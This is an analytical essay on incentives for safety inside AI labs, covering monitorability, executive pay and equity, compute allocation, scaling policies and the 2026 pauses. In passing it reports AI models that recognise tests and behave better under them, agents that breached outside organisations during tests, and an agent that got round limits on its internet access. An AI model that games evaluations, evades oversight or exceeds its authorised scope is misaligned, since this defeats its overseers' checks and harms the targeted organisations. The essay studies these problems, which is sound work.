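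Lower monitorability also makes some improvements in safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models misbehaved in 1% of the tasks, but the monitor caught 80% of Sol's cases and 40% of Astra's, the flags would fall from 432 to 216 with no change in behaviour. Hidden reasoning may not reduce detection that much, because OpenAI's monitors also cover a model's actions. Astra also did better on other alignment tests. Still, a manager who paid a team for fewer flags would be rewarding either less misbehaviour or less detection, whichever was easier to achieve.

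The lab could score monitorability separately. Otherwise, a team that adopts a more efficient architecture gets credit for the speed but is not penalized when monitors can no longer read the model's reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is meant to show how a model will behave in real use. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate is then 5%. In general, the measured rate is

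(1 − *a*) × *f*

where *f* is the real failure rate and *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises.

The measured rate halves if a team halves *f*, but it also halves if the team does nothing and *a* rises from zero to 50%. If more capable models are better at spotting tests, the safety score will rise with capability even if real behaviour doesn't change. Rewarding the score could make this worse, because training a model on scenarios that look like the test may teach it to recognise tests rather than how to behave elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to the AI model itself and likewise predict that it will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

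Safety tests can also miss serious problems because they don't include the situations in which those problems appear. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. The earlier audits may have failed because they lacked such situations, whether or not the models knew they were being tested.

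Labs can try to measure models' awareness of being tested and reject training methods that increase it, as Chen and colleagues did when training the larger models. Awareness is easiest to measure when a model's chain of thought includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. This check is less reliable for models such as Astra, whose reasoning reveals less. Labs can also compare test results with samples of real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test, but finding rare failures would take a very large sample.

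## Pay, computing power and release decisions inside AI labs

Safety tests protect people only if someone at the lab has a reason to act on the results, and outsiders know little about whether anyone does. Anthropic had to disclose some of its pay and decision-making in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Most other evidence comes from company announcements, press reports and former employees, who are probably less content than those who stay.

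### What Anthropic pays its leaders for

Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. His salary was about $650,000, and stock and options accounted for $13.3 million. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, received the same salary and awards. Anthropic says it pays mostly in equity to keep its leaders and to align their interests with long-term shareholder value.

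According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the stock awards required the executive to stay at the company and the company's registration for the share sale to take effect. Neither condition concerns safety. Microsoft published how much of its chief executive's bonus depended on security, but these accounts of Anthropic's filing give no comparable weighting. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report its top executives' pay every year, so any such weighting should become easier to see.

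Tying part of a yearly bonus to safety would hardly matter to the founders. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic's seven co-founders together owned nearly $150 billion of stock, an average of about $21 billion each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a tenth of Dario Amodei's 2025 pay had depended on safety, $1.8 million would have been at stake. An average founder's holding gains or loses that much when the share price moves by less than 0.01%.

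The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but a 0.04% move in the share price still changes the value of the 20% an average founder would keep by $1.8 million. Their financial interest in safety therefore depends almost entirely on how investors react to safe and unsafe conduct.

The board could still use pay to reward safety lower down in the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. A second article on the prospectus, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), reports that he also chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. He therefore hears about safety problems and can propose adjusting pay in response.

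Directors who aren't employees will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so most of their pay will depend on the share price. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects a majority of the board, gets a fixed fee instead. Like a risk evaluator paid in cash rather than equity, the chair therefore loses no pay by objecting to a profitable release.

### Shares for researchers

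The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A few very highly paid researchers could raise that average well above what most staff receive. An employee who had kept four awards of that size, worth $6 million in total, would lose $300,000 if a safety warning lowered the company's value by 5%.

Equity gives the same person much less reason to search thoroughly for failures. Anthropic's shares fell 13% during trading on 19 November, from $111.50 to $97.17, according to *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German finance site finanzen.net. No individual researcher controlled the reasons for the fall. One person's careful testing has no visible effect on a price that moves that much, but a delay to a flagship model might have one. Equity is therefore likely to influence safety staff more when they vote on a release than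 when they plan an ordinary week's work.

The timing of share sales also matters. The same article reports that some of the Anthropic shares held by employees could be traded from the first day. An employee who can sell next month may care more about next month's launch than about a disaster in five years.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five days later he was back. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, "who held valuable equity in the company". The episode shows that staff with equity can help to defeat a board that was designed not to care about profit. It doesn't show that they acted for the money, because they may also have liked Altman or feared that the company would collapse without him.

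Anthropic has tried to give extra influence to employees who keep less of their stock. According to the newsletter thezvi, employees will get special voting shares for certain decisions, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged most of their shares has less personal wealth at risk if a release is delayed. But people usually give to causes they care about, and those causes also receive less when the share price falls.

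At least one researcher gave up equity to warn the public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, according to NDTV. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports his warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety. He described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, according to The State of AI, a newsletter citing his interview with the Wall Street Journal. Giving up equity makes it more believable that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger, and he had only a few months at one company to judge it.

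### The claim that capability and safety support each other

Anthropic told investors that one of its main advantages over competitors is a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the claim is true, a lab could reward capability strongly without much harm to safety.

Anthropic's own list of risks describes several ways in which they might not be.

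- Models could develop so quickly that Anthropic can't put adequate safety measures in place in time, and AI that helps with research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.
- Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it can't guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
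- Some capabilities may come to light only after release, and withdrawing or retraining the model would then be expensive, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

These statements don't strictly contradict the claim about culture. Safety work could make Anthropic's models more useful, and capable models could speed up safety work, while capability still improved faster than safety. The phrase "mutually reinforcing" concerns whether safety work has side benefits for capability, while the risk list concerns whether there will be enough safety work.

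Neither passage is neutral evidence, because a company selling shares wants its culture to sound like a commercial strength. It also wants to list every danger it can think of, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a loss they were warned about. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages and SpaceX's to 38, but the difference is a poor measure of how much riskier Anthropic's business is.

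Anthropic warned that a serious incident at *any* frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This risk gives an economic reason to doubt that the market will reward enough safety. Suppose an incident at any one of four labs would cost each of them $50 billion. A lab deciding how much to spend on prevention would count its own $50 billion loss and ignore the other labs' $150 billion, as well as the harm to everyone else. Even if capability and safety each made the other more profitable for a lab, every lab would still do too little safety work.

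Critics have mostly attacked the filing for what it leaves out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that it covers the dangers to investors but barely covers those to the rest of the public. He wants AI companies to publish a second kind of prospectus for everyone else. After a close reading, the newsletter thezvi concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It also noted that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The filing also lists as a risk that this process might outpace the company's safeguards.

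Anthropic told investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* points out that progress towards such a purpose is much harder to measure than profit. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) similarly recalls that Google promised not to be evil when it went public in 2004 and faced federal charges over users' privacy seven years later.

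### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. This remains the best-known case of a lab publicly committing a share of its computing power to safety.

In May 2024 both leaders of the team left, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Altman acknowledged Leike's criticisms and said the company had "a lot more to do".

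OpenAI may not have broken the literal terms of its pledge by then. The pledge set no yearly minimum, so the company could have provided all the computing power in the last months before the summer of 2027. But the team had received neither the processors nor a date for getting them, and it couldn't do research with processors that might arrive three years later.

The pledge was also less generous than it sounds, because it was a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In Gan's model, a lab's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, 20% of what a lab had in July 2023 would be only 0.3% of what it had three years later. A useful pledge would state a share of current computing power, the period over which the lab will measure it, and what counts as safety research.

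### How researchers get processors

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that some researchers working outside the main language models had been refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

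Both accounts could be accurate, since a project on language models can also be long-term and foundational. Neither account shows how much goes to safety research. "Foundational research" could include a great deal of safety work or very little.

When executives decide which proposals get computing power, their priorities strongly influence research even if no bonus formula mentions them. A researcher who expects a proposal on rare failures to be refused will probably propose something else. Executives then refuse fewer proposals and may conclude that safety researchers have all the processors they want.

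Anthropic's accounts show why any manager would be reluctant to give up processors. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. According to finanzen.net, it attributed the change mainly to spending $5 billion on computing power bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. When a lab is buying extra capacity at those prices, each processor that a safety team uses costs it more than the average price. Anthropic had already told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, and the shortage intensifies that competition.

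### Safety teams inside or outside research

When OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024, it said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research. It went further in 2026, placing safety under research in July and ending its separate preparedness team in August. It had set up that team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models.

There are good arguments for integrating safety research with model development. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can see problems while they are still easy to fix, and are more likely to get early versions of the model and the tools for studying it. A single head of research is also responsible for both capability and safety, so nobody can raise the benchmark score and leave another department to fix the resulting safety problems.

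The case for making a safety team independent of the head of research is that this person would otherwise decide how hard to look for problems, how many processors to use in looking, and what to do with the findings. If the lab judges the head of research mainly on new models, a safety team that reports to that person has little protection when it finds something inconvenient. Banks that gave their risk officers more standing tended to do better in the financial crisis.

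A lab can organize different kinds of safety work differently. The people who make models safer probably belong with the people who train them. Those who test whether a model is fit for release have a greater need for their own budget and direct access to the board, because their job is to report problems the others missed.

Anthropic's main independent check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The directors it elects form a majority of the board. But the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. According to thezvi, the co-founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees side with them. Thezvi adds that the trustees seem better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety in particular. The Los Angeles Times considers it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were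 no longer devoted to safety.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, worked like a gate in a bonus plan, which is a condition that must be met before any bonus is paid. The company promised not to train or release more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Other labs adopted similar policies, all of them voluntary.

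Anthropic has since loosened its policy more than once. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully keeping that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, and that the current version set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete accepted that those thresholds existed but said the original promise had also covered detailed early-warning tests.

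The October 2024 revision also replaced numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, an independent organisation that grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and to 1.7 a year later, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but nonbinding. The newsletter Memorandum reported that Anthropic would consider pausing only if it was leading the field *and* the risk of catastrophe was material. Semafor also reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

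A serious argument for this condition is that if a lab in second place stops, the leader carries on and the world may be little safer. But a lab's position is a matter of opinion, and the condition gives managers a financial reason to understate it. If each of two labs with such a policy believes the other is slightly ahead, neither pauses, however dangerous both think the next model is. A pause by one lab may also have a larger effect than this argument implies. In Gan's model of a race, when one lab slows down, its rivals do too, although by less.

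### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work that year, regardless of what their policies required. The table lists the main decisions and what happened before each one.

| Month | Decision | What had happened beforehand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that fell short of stricter controls | It couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk | Company statement |
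| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test | Company statement |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Company statement |
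| September | OpenAI released Astra but limited access to its full cyber capabilities | It had placed Astra at the highest level of cyber risk | Company statement |
| September | OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on its internet access | Company statement |
| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests | Press report |

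Three of the six decisions, including OpenAI's September pause, followed an incident. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that bypassed internet filters on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government sites.

The other three look more like gates. OpenAI's policy defines levels of dangerous capability in advance, and the company added controls when Astra approached the highest level. It still released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached that level. The policy therefore affected the terms of release more than whether OpenAI released the model. That could be the right outcome if the controls work.

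GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model failing a safety test and not reaching the public. It also has the weakest source, because the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI didn't announce it first. The failure concerned models exceeding what they were authorised to do, the same behaviour that had embarrassed OpenAI all summer. By September, therefore, safety had become a condition of release at OpenAI, at least for a danger that had already caused harm. There is less evidence that this was true of dangers that hadn't yet caused an incident, and it consists mainly of the restrictions on Astra's cyber capabilities.

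Shelving one version of a model may also cost a lab less than it seems. By late October thezvi was expecting a version 6.2 of Astra, so OpenAI may have lost weeks of sales to its rivals without giving up the whole line of models.

Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, but it continued to release models. *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, in The Business Times, reports that the company released what it called its best and most powerful model ten days after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. The release was consistent with his call, because Anthropic's position is that the whole industry has to slow down together, but it also meant that the company had so far given up nothing as a result of the call.

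### What staff gain or lose during a pause

A pause in capability work could increase safety effort without any change to a lab's bonus plan. In the two-task model with *k* = 0.5, a bonus that is 80% capability and 20% safety leaves safety effort 0.27 units below its level on a flat salary. If a pause makes capability work impossible for a while, the capability reward disappears, and the same small safety reward raises safety effort to 0.27 units above the flat-salary level.

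A pause has this effect only if it is broad enough. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. Researchers could still design the next training run, which would earn them credit when training resumed. A team that expects to restart in two weeks may use the time to prepare to move faster.

A very broad pause can also stop safety work. OpenAI's September pause covered both evaluation and training, and Anthropic's August pause stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Both labs had good reason to pause, since their models had done damage during testing. But people who study how the most capable models fail can do less when they can't run them.

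The condition for ending a pause matters more than its length. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This gives capability researchers a reason to help build the safeguards, because nobody can train until they are ready. But researchers and shareholders have just as strong a reason to argue that the safeguards are ready already. A fixed two-week pause creates neither incentive, because training resumes on the same day regardless.

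A lab still has to pay its bills while training is paused. Anthropic's payment commitments for the year from 30 September 2026 come to about $71 billion, or roughly $195 million a day, almost entirely for computing power and infrastructure. Not all of this money is wasted during a pause, because the lab can use the processors to serve customers. It could also lend them to safety researchers, who would otherwise have to compete for them. Announcing the choice in advance would show staff what the pause is for.

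### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Thezvi emphasises that Anthropic treats its other proposals differently and will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Embedded evaluators could provide some of the information missing from the labs' own figures. They can see failed tests that never appear in a release report and notice when a safety team is denied processors. They could also check whether a pause ended because the safeguards worked or because the company was losing sales.

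Evaluators' independence will depend partly on who pays them, whether they can work for the lab afterwards, and whether they can publish without its approval. An evaluator who hopes for a job and valuable shares at a lab worth $2 trillion would face much the same temptation as the firms that monitored air quality in Chinese cities, even if no one offered a contract.
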